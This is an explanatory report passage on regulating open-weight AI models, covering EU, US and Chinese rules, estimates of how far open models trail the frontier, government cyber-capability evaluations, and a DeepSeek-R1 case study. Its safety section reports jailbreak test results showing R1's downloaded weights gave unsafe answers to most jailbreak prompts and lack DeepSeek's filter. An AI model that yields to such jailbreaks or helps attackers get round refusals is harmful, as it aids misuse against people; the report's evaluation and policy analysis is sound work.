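Foreign companies can fall under these laws without having a local office. The EU Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, and offering weights for download can count. Before putting a model on that market, a developer outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it whom the authorities can contact, unless the model is open-source and without systemic risk. If Kimi K3 used slightly less than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and came with a suitable licence, Moonshot would still have to provide a copyright policy and a training summary, but it wouldn't need a representative in the EU.

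California's law can also apply to a developer with no office in the state. Its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy, so publishing weights counts. New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A Chinese developer that trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and put the weights online could therefore have duties under both laws.

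A law that covers a developer can still be hard to enforce against it. A fine is easiest to collect from a company with local assets or customers that it doesn't want to lose. Z.ai, for example, sells its models through American cloud services such as Amazon's, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), so it has some business to lose. A company that only uploads a model for others to download has much less to lose. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the market, but it can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

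The law may therefore apply to a smaller developer with no sales abroad but have no effect on it. The American government has more leverage over Chinese developers through other laws, particularly those on chips. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Moonshot could be punished if it did, but that would not depend on whether it had tested its model.

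### Washington's reach over its own companies

The US government can act much faster against a domestic developer. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to offer its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The government had previously applied export controls to the chips used to train models but never to a model itself. It later reversed its decision on Fable 5.

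No regulator could cut off access to an open-weight model this way, because its developer can't turn it off. The day after the directive, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and advertised access without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. An article in Lawfare describes both releases as responses to the directive, though the directive can have influenced only their timing and marketing, since a day or two is too short to train a serious model. Still, customers who had just lost access to Fable 5 had a good reason to prefer a model that nobody could turn off.

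### Does the White House framework exempt Chinese models?

Also in June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary testing programme. Companies can give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials explained the details to AI companies at a closed meeting on 4 August. The government had not published the framework when the first reports appeared, and might never publish it.

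Open-weight models from Chinese companies would not be subject to the tests, according to people familiar with that meeting cited in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. This is probably accurate, but it makes the exemption sound like a concession to China. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that draws on American media, describes an exemption for American open-weight models. It says companies would submit only closed American models with state-of-the-art abilities in cyber security and hacking. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, describe an exemption for open models in general.

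The three accounts are consistent if the framework leaves out all open-weight models, whoever made them. That is the most likely reading, though nobody outside the meeting can check it against the text. An exemption changes little anyway, because the programme is voluntary. Moonshot had no duty to submit Kimi K3, and the American government had no obvious way to make it do so.

The programme may be less voluntary for the companies in it. Xinhua reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google will very probably have to take part, and that some people in the industry think releasing a model without the review is risky. It isn't clear which models count as state of the art, and developers may disagree with the White House about that. An open-weight model could face a review later if its abilities improved sharply.

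The administration argues that formal rules would be too slow. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said that a regulatory regime would be out of date within 48 hours of being finished. He also wants to support American open-source AI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that open-weight models help security. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has instead called for mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models.

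Amodei has the better argument about where to test. Testing before release matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because the developer can't fix an open-weight model after release. An American exemption could at least be narrowed, since American developers are within regulators' reach, but that would not affect Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

### China's draft export restrictions

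China's government is the one that can regulate Moonshot, and on 16 October 2026 it proposed export rules that would apply to the weights themselves. The draft, from the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology, would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. Six of the AI entries are bans and 17 are restrictions, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The bans include AI that generates and mutates malicious code. Exporting AI that helps find software vulnerabilities, which defenders also need, would require a licence.

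A large model would fall under the restrictions if it met any one of three tests:

1. Its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.
2. It has at least 2 trillion weights.
3. It is among the world's top ten on a measure such as overall performance, specialised abilities, volume of use, safety or training efficiency.

The compute test would currently cover no Chinese model. The second test, a threshold of 2 trillion weights, would cover four by ChinaTalk's count, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. Many Chinese developers save compute by using designs in which only a small part of a very large network works on any given request, so training takes less computation than the model's size suggests. The number of weights is therefore a better guide than training compute to which Chinese models are the most advanced, although a developer could avoid the second test by keeping its next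 model just under the threshold. The third test is the broadest, since rankings often disagree and the draft doesn't specify which to use.

Meeting a test wouldn't stop a company from selling access to its model. The restrictions cover the transfer of technology out of China, including weights, source code and training methods. According to a Commerce Ministry question-and-answer document reprinted in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), foreigners could still use a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface. Installing the model abroad would count as an export, though a company could get an automatic licence to install it on its own overseas cloud.

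Automatic licences would also be available for publishing technology as open source, and the ministry expects to approve these applications almost as soon as it receives them. The rules would not cover anything already public. ChinaTalk points out that this exemption gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

The licences and bans were still only proposals in mid-November, but the announcement's registration rule took effect at once. Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies before they transfer ownership abroad, license the technology for use abroad, or come under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add other situations. The rule on ownership follows the case of Manus, a Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to be sold to Meta. Beijing later had the deal reversed. Moving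 the head office abroad would no longer take a company out of China's jurisdiction.

None of this requires a developer to test a model for dangers to people outside China. The ministry cites the risk of misuse by criminals and other non-state groups as a reason for the rules, but the controls also protect Chinese intellectual property. If the controls kept dangerous model weights inside China, other countries would benefit from a decision they had no part in.

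### Is Beijing closing its models?

Some signs suggest that China may restrict open models. Reuters reported in July 2026 that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, and that the options included barring public release. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that China's standards body has started drafting rules on how developers release and reuse open models. After the October draft, Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS wrote in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* that it signalled a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models.

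In spring 2026 Alibaba kept the weights of its most advanced Qwen model private for the first time. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* attributes this to a business decision rather than a state order, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all released open-weight models afterwards. If the state had ordered Alibaba to stop releasing weights, it would probably have stopped the other three too. A company that wants to charge for its best model has an obvious reason to keep its weights private, and by July the top products of both Alibaba and ByteDance were closed.

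The other reading, which Thorbecke takes in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, is that Beijing wants to be able to close its models but isn't doing so now. Automatic licences for open-source releases are good evidence for this, since a government that wanted to stop such releases would be unlikely to promise immediate approval. China also gains from openness. Its developers supply nearly all the world's up-to-date open-weight language models, and other governments have come to rely on them. Singapore's national model, Sea-Lion, is built on Qwen. President Xi called for more open source at a conference in Shanghai in July, though in the same speech he asked for laws and early-warning systems to keep AI secure.

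Beijing seems more likely to change its mind after a serious cyberattack using a Chinese model than over fears that open models could help dissidents, given how much of the October draft concerns hacking. The dissident theory is common, but it is doubtful, according to an August 2026 commentary in Tech Policy Press, because anyone who wants to reach large numbers of people in China must get past identity checks and surveillance, with or without AI.

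Thorbecke's reading fits the draft better. Chilukuri's may still prove right, because officials could later refuse licences that they at first grant automatically, and the rules would cover more models each year even if the text stayed the same. The Straits Times reports that in September Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion weights, at least two and a half times the draft's limit. If the rules are adopted unchanged, Alibaba would need a licence to publish any of these models.

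## How far do open-weight models trail the frontier?

China's draft export rules matter abroad because the best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the frontier. Most estimates from 2026 put the gap at three to eight months, though a few go as high as ten. The estimates differ largely because researchers use different tests.

### How to measure a lag

To measure the lag, researchers pick a test score and count the time between the first closed model to reach it and the first open-weight model to do so. Epoch AI reports that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 had fallen just short of that score, at about 150, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed it on 18 November 2025 with 153.5. The lag was 153 days, or about five months.

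A small change in a model's score can greatly change its estimated lag. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 1.6 points lower, it would only have matched GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and its lag would have been more than eight months. Epoch's margin of error for Kimi K2.6's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so the lag of a single model is weak evidence.

The gap in points can grow while the lag in months stays the same. When Kimi K2.6 came out, GPT-5.4 Pro was 6.1 points ahead of it. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro and the gap grew to 7.8 points, but Kimi K2.6 had still reached its level five months after the frontier did. Points also can't be converted into months at a fixed rate, because progress is uneven. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, but the best score rose by six points between mid-September and mid-December 2024 and by only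 two between then and the end of March 2025.

The five-month figure is also backward-looking, because it measures how long ago closed models first reached the level that open-weight models have now. A government preparing for a new hazard would rather know when an open-weight model will match GPT-5.5 Pro, and nobody can measure that until it happens. Averaging the time open-weight models took to catch up with recent closed models would underestimate the wait, because it would leave out the long gaps that haven't closed yet.

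The lag also grows between releases. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculates that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had replaced it. Estimates that use only release days therefore measure the lag when it is smallest.

### Estimates of overall capability

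Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that leading open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months since January 2023, or about seven points on its index. In May 2026 it put the average since January at four months, or eight points.

Four months is probably a low estimate. At 14 points a year, an eight-point gap would take about seven months to close. Applying the simple method above to Epoch's own scores gives lags of about six months for Kimi K2.5, eight for Z.ai's GLM-5.1 and five for Kimi K2.6. But GLM-5.1 scored only 0.06 points below GPT-5, so a method that treated near-equal scores as a match would give shorter lags.

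Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since the first closed model with the same score became publicly available, using an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. By this measure, several leading open-weight models were roughly two to six months behind when their weights came out. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in summer 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December 2026.

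The difference between Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro matters for China's export rules. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights and American ones kept their present pace, new capabilities would take about six months to reach open-weight models by this index, instead of about three. American developers could still build on the Chinese models already published.

*How far behind are open models?* (2026), an analysis by the people who run the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, found longer lags. It covers 17 benchmarks, nine of them public and eight private, meaning their owners try to keep the questions off the internet. For each benchmark, the analysis used a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross each one. This gave about 110 gaps. Open-weight models were four to six months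 behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also found a longer lag. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and judged it about eight months behind the best American models, roughly level with GPT-5.

CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260 on a scale where every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times higher. The method comes from school testing, where examiners use pupils' answers to estimate both the pupils' ability and the questions' difficulty. CAISI gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−(θ−δ)</sup>). A model therefore succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty.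 CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to scores.

### Why the choice of test matters so much

DeepSeek's own results showed V4 Pro performing about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI found a lag of about eight months, using a set of tests it had committed to in advance. The table shows some of CAISI's results as the percentage of tasks solved.

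| Benchmark | Public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench (software) | No | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Partly | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | Yes | 32 | 46 | 71 |

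Contamination could explain part of this pattern. If a public benchmark's questions and answers get into a model's training data, the model can score well by remembering them. Developers can also train a model on tasks similar to the benchmark's, which improves its score more than its general ability. *How far behind are open models?* suggests that both happen to some extent with open models. It also speculates that open-weight models may be even further behind on real work than on private benchmarks, because large closed developers have more business customers and care less about benchmark scores.

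Contamination can't explain all of the apparent difference between public and private tests, though. CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of difficult hacking challenges, is public, and DeepSeek V4 Pro still did much worse on it than GPT-5.5. The three models did about equally well in mathematics partly because the test was too easy to separate them. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so it is a mistake to compare models from different years on one fixed set. Some of the apparent difference between public and private tests may therefore come from comparing old, easy tests with new, hard ones.

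Private tests may also overstate the lag. Testers often run open-weight models through independent hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a bug in the host's software can lower a model's scores. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and has access to most of its problems. Testing closed models on ARC-AGI sends the questions through the developers' own systems, so those questions could leak into later training.

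CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own cloud servers. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, so a faulty set-up is unlikely to explain the eight-month lag.

CAISI's next evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 ranked between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding. On PortBench, which Z.ai couldn't have trained on, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. The fall in the lag from eight months to six may not mean that open-weight models were catching up, because CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 don't include ARC-AGI-2, one of the tests on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had done badly.

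None of these estimates includes the time a developer has a closed model before releasing it. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a developer has a model for three months before releasing it, the true lag is three months longer than the measured one.

For someone planning an attack, the gap may be smaller than the estimates suggest. CAISI tested the American models with some safeguards switched off, and the public can't use them that way. An open-weight model six months behind that does what the attacker asks may be more useful than a frontier model that blocks the request.

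### Cyber capabilities

The most detailed measurements of the lag are in cyber security. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in July 2026. Its internal tests had found lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports two kinds of test.

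The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks in areas such as finding vulnerabilities, reverse engineering software, and cryptography. A data analyst with little security knowledge could do the easiest tasks, while the hardest needed at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as the five-month-older Claude Opus 4.5. CAISI, a separate institute using different tests, also matched GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities with those of Opus 4.6.

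The second kind was a simulated company network that a model had to attack on its own. In one of these, called The Last Ones, an attacker must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a leading cyber model even when new.

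AISI considers the network results weaker evidence, because it has few such networks and a model may get stuck because it plans badly over long tasks, not because it lacks hacking skills. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks the difference suggests that open-weight models are sometimes worse at applying their abilities to new situations. In *Import AI 465*, he also suspects that Moonshot tuned Kimi K3 to benchmarks. Anthropic competes with these developers, but CAISI's results on PortBench are consistent with his view.

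AISI's tests may slightly underestimate open-weight models, because its staff didn't try to get the best possible performance out of them. AISI also found these models much cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On narrow tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro $0.28. A user could run DeepSeek V4 Pro more than 40 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 attempt, which partly makes up for its lower success rate on tasks it can sometimes solve.

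The improvement since 2025 may not last. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all came out before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives an early indication of the gap. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder. In 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved the test's most serious result, which is running any code the attacker likes on the target. The leading models achieved it in about 20.

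The two institutes didn't convert these scores into a lag in months. But GPT-5.5, which came out 12 weeks before Kimi K3, had scored 41% on ExploitBench in CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2. If the scores are comparable, open-weight models had gone at least 12 weeks without matching GPT-5.5 on this test by the time Kimi K3 came out.

Kimi K3 did better in The Last Ones, reaching step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. That one success matters more than the average if an attacker can keep trying. However, the simulated network has no defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. On a real network, failed attempts could alert the victim.

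By October, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. This lag is at the upper end of AISI's range from July. The lag may have grown after the April jumps, but Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so comparing their estimates can't settle whether it did. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months in working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture.

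### Is the gap growing?

The studies disagree about the trend. AISI found that the gap in cyber capabilities had narrowed since 2025. Epoch AI's average gap in overall capability rose from three months to four. CAISI describes the American lead over China as roughly eight months throughout. According to *How far behind are open models?*, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has since grown on both public and private benchmarks. But a trend measured from the smallest gap on record is likely to rise, so this finding is compatible with a gap that has changed little over a longer period.

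The choice of benchmark can also create a trend. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), the founder of the AI company Doubleword, fitted a straight line to the lags on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December. That date appears in the partly joking title, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. When Dborin did the same for 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the frontier by 93 days on the related index that Raschka uses.

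Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (November 2026) makes the most dramatic recent claim, a forecast that the gap could widen to nine months if American chip rules and new defences against distillation hold Chinese developers back. The article starts from Mozilla's estimate of three to six months but doesn't show how it arrived at nine. It also notes that Artificial Analysis had recently changed its main index in a way that lowered Chinese models' relative position, so part of their apparent decline comes from the change in scoring.

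Private benchmarks already showed a lag of eight to ten months in mid-2026, so a nine-month lag wouldn't be new by that measure. On Raschka's index, however, Kimi K3.1 Pro had one of the shortest lags of any major open-weight release. That short lag doesn't refute the forecast, because Moonshot published the model two weeks before the new chip rule took effect.

The forecast could still come true if the next strong open-weight model is delayed. Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September 2026, so if no better open-weight model appeared, the lag on Raschka's index would reach nine months at the start of June 2027. One of Reuters' sources thought Kimi K4 might not appear until about then, but another developer could publish a better open-weight model first. A method that counts only gaps open-weight models have already closed would be slow to show the delay, because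 it gets no new data until the next strong release.

The evidence suggests that open-weight models trail the frontier by about three to six months on general indexes, four to seven on cyber tasks, and six to ten on the harder or private tests of general ability. It doesn't clearly show whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Governments worried about misuse should give more weight to the tests most closely related to the hazard than to general indexes. However, as of early December 2026, neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have published results for the newest models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo, although anyone could already download both.

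## What did the release of DeepSeek-R1 show?

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. OpenAI had released the first version of o1, o1-preview, about 4.3 months earlier. DeepSeek was less than two years old. *What DeepSeek r1 Means* (Ball, 2025) describes it as a spin-off from High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that already used large AI systems for trading. Within a week, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded on Apple's App Store, and on 27 January Nvidia's share price fell 17%.

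DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model, and allowed customers to train other models on R1's outputs (DeepSeek, 2025). It did not release the training data. By September 2025, people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

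### How DeepSeek made R1

DeepSeek built R1 on its existing model, DeepSeek-V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a network of 671 billion weights, most of them grouped into small sub-networks called experts. The network uses only a few experts in each layer to process a token, so only 37 billion weights are active for each token. DeepSeek pre-trained this network on 14.8 trillion tokens and published the weights in December 2024.

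The next stage was reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a computer could check. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model wrote 16 answers to each problem. A program rewarded each answer for being correct and for setting out the reasoning in the required format. The training algorithm then compared each reward r with the others in its group:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

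Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets a score of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Without needing anyone to write a worked solution, the algorithm adjusts the weights to make answers with positive scores more likely, while limiting how far the model can change at each step.

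The accuracy of DeepSeek's R1-Zero model on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. The model's answers also grew longer, because it checked its work and tried other approaches more often.

This method needs a good base model. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all get the same reward and the algorithm has nothing to learn from. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* therefore argues that getting a model like V3 was most of the difficulty.

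R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English, and the model was poor at tasks such as writing. DeepSeek went back to the V3 base model, fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable examples, and repeated the reinforcement learning, this time with a reward for keeping to one language. DeepSeek then used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 worked solutions, added 200,000 examples of other tasks, and fine-tuned the base model on the whole set. A last round of reinforcement learning added rewards for helpful and harmless answers.

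DeepSeek also used those 800,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights, from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. It claimed that the two largest matched OpenAI's o1-mini. Ball notes that the smaller ones could run on a reasonably good laptop, where no company could monitor their use.

### How R1 compared with o1

In September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. Its supplement, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), includes the scores below. All are percentages except the Codeforces figures, which give the share of human competitors the model beat.

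| Benchmark | R1 | o1 | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 79.8 | 79.2 | 39.2 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 97.3 | 96.4 | 90.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 71.5 | 75.7 | 59.1 |
| Codeforces (competitive coding) | 96.3 | 96.6 | 58.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 49.2 | 48.9 | 42.0 |
| Aider-Polyglot (software) | 53.3 | 61.7 | 49.6 |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 30.1 | 47.0 | 24.9 |

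Epoch AI counted 11 benchmarks with scores for both of the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, and o1 was ahead on six. It suspected that o1 was slightly better overall, since companies tend to publish results that favor their own models. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China.

A later test supports that view. The AIME 2025 questions came out after DeepSeek had finished training R1, so the model couldn't have memorised them. R1 solved 75% of them, close to o1's 80%.

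The size of OpenAI's lead depends on the starting date. The version of o1 in the table dates from 17 December 2024, five weeks before R1. But OpenAI had shown what this kind of training could do in September, and by January it had announced a stronger model, o3, but not released it to the public. According to Ball, many observers had assumed that OpenAI's method was years ahead of any foreign rival's, which was wrong whichever date is used.

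### What did the $5.6 million pay for?

Many news stories said DeepSeek had built its model for about $5.6 million. The figure comes from the V3 report, which multiplies 2.788 million Nvidia H800 chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours, and most of the rest went to training the model to handle longer texts.

DeepSeek's report states that its cost figure excludes earlier research and experiments. Heim and Huang's *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss* adds staff, data and infrastructure to the excluded costs. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that Bank of America called the cost claim "misleading". That is a fair criticism of how people used the figure, but a less fair one of DeepSeek, which printed the exclusions next to it.

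The $5.6 million also excludes the cost of turning V3 into R1. DeepSeek first disclosed that cost in the *Nature* supplement, as 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rental price. R1-Zero took 101,000 of those hours, the final R1 took 41,000, and preparing the fine-tuning data took 5,000. The CTV News headline *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* makes this look like the cost of the whole model. Training V3 and turning it into R1 cost about $5.9 million in total. That figure still excludes the experiments, some of which DeepSeek ran on a smaller model and different chips.

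In early 2025, Epoch AI guessed that the second stage, which most impressed the public, cost about $1 million. The guess was more than three times too high. Epoch had assumed from DeepSeek's earlier work that each training step used about 65,000 answers, but the real number was 512.

DeepSeek's total spending was far larger than the figure for V3. Heim and Huang report that it ran Asia's first cluster of 10,000 A100 chips and reportedly had 50,000 H800s. Nobody has confirmed the H800 number, but if it is right, renting those chips for a year at $2 an hour would cost $876 million, about 157 times the V3 figure. DeepSeek may have paid much less, since it could use chips it already owned. A fleet that size could do V3's final training run in 56 hours, leaving the rest of the year for experiments and serving customers.

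The comparison with American companies was also lopsided. Dario Amodei denied that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. He put the training cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, at a few tens of millions of dollars, according to *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*. That is perhaps five to ten times V3's cost, if both companies counted the same expenses.

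R1's price to customers is poor evidence of its training cost. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens and OpenAI charged $60 for o1, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's profit margin explained most of the difference.

### How much compute did R1 take?

The rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token applies here too, but only to the active weights. For each token, every active weight takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and four when the algorithm works out how to correct it. For V3 this gives:

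6 × (37 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (14.8 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

This estimate is about a third of the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The formula is rough, partly because it leaves out some of the computation that relates tokens to one another.

DeepSeek's reported chip-hours are consistent with the estimate of 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI assumes that each H800 could perform 1.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so 2.664 million hours at full speed would give 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The estimate is 23% of that, which is believable because the model's experts sit on many different chips, which spend much of their time exchanging data. Epoch AI thinks the reported cost is, if anything, high for a model of this design. Both calculations rely on DeepSeek's own numbers, but to hide a much larger run, DeepSeek would have had to falsify its chip-hours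 and its token count consistently.

R1's later training changes little. If the chips ran at the same 23% of full speed, that training and the training on longer texts would bring the total to about 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Even if the chips had run at full speed during those later stages, the total would be 4.7 × 10<sup>24</sup>, less than half the EU's threshold. Epoch AI's current estimate for R1, 4.0 × 10<sup>24</sup>, lies between the two.

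R1 therefore matched one of the best models in the world while using far less compute than the EU's line, and less than a twentieth of the line that California later adopted. DeepSeek's use of experts explains much of this low compute. If all 671 billion weights had worked on every token, the same formula would give 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, six times the EU's line. Efficient training also helped. Epoch AI notes that Meta's Llama 3 70B used about twice as much compute as V3 and performed significantly worse.

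The EU's duties for AI developers began only in August 2025, so R1's earlier release did not break them. If they had applied, R1 would have been in the lower tier unless the Commission designated it for the higher one.

The reinforcement learning is even harder to catch with a compute threshold. V3's weights were already public, so another company could have tried to turn them into something like R1. The whole second stage took at most 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, less than a third of V3's compute. That means the company wouldn't have become responsible for the model as its provider under the European Commission's later guidelines.

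### How safe was R1?

DeepSeek's most detailed safety test used 1,120 questions in Chinese and English on subjects such as discrimination, violence, drugs and cybercrime. DeepSeek then repeated the test with jailbreaks, which are instructions written to get round a model's refusals. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4o rated unsafe.

| Model | Plain question | With a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
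| R1, weights alone | 25.2 | 85.9 |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| V3, weights alone | 17.6 | 36.4 |
| o1 | 9.0 | 12.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 30.4 |

The filter is separate software that runs on DeepSeek's own service. It looks for suspicious keywords and sends any conversation that contains them to V3, which decides whether to withdraw the answer. People who download R1 don't get the filter and would have to build their own. DeepSeek advises companies that host R1 to do so, but it can't make them.

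The figures for the American models reflect whatever filters their developers use. Comparing them with figures for R1's weights alone would be unfair to DeepSeek's service, but it is the right comparison for someone choosing between downloading R1 and using a closed model. R1's weights were also much easier to jailbreak than V3's, even though both models share a base and DeepSeek had trained R1 to give harmless answers. The training that made R1 better at reasoning may also have made it easier to manipulate.

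R1's results look much better in outside tests that use plain requests. Stanford's HELM project gave R1 97.5% and o1 99% on Simple Safety Tests, a set of openly harmful questions. A model that does well on such tests can still comply with harmful requests from a determined user.

None of these tests measures how much R1 could help someone carry out an attack, since an answer can count as unsafe without being useful to an attacker. Ball judged in January 2025 that neither o1 nor R1 was capable enough for truly dangerous uses, such as large cyberattacks that a model carries out by itself.

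### R1 and the four conditions

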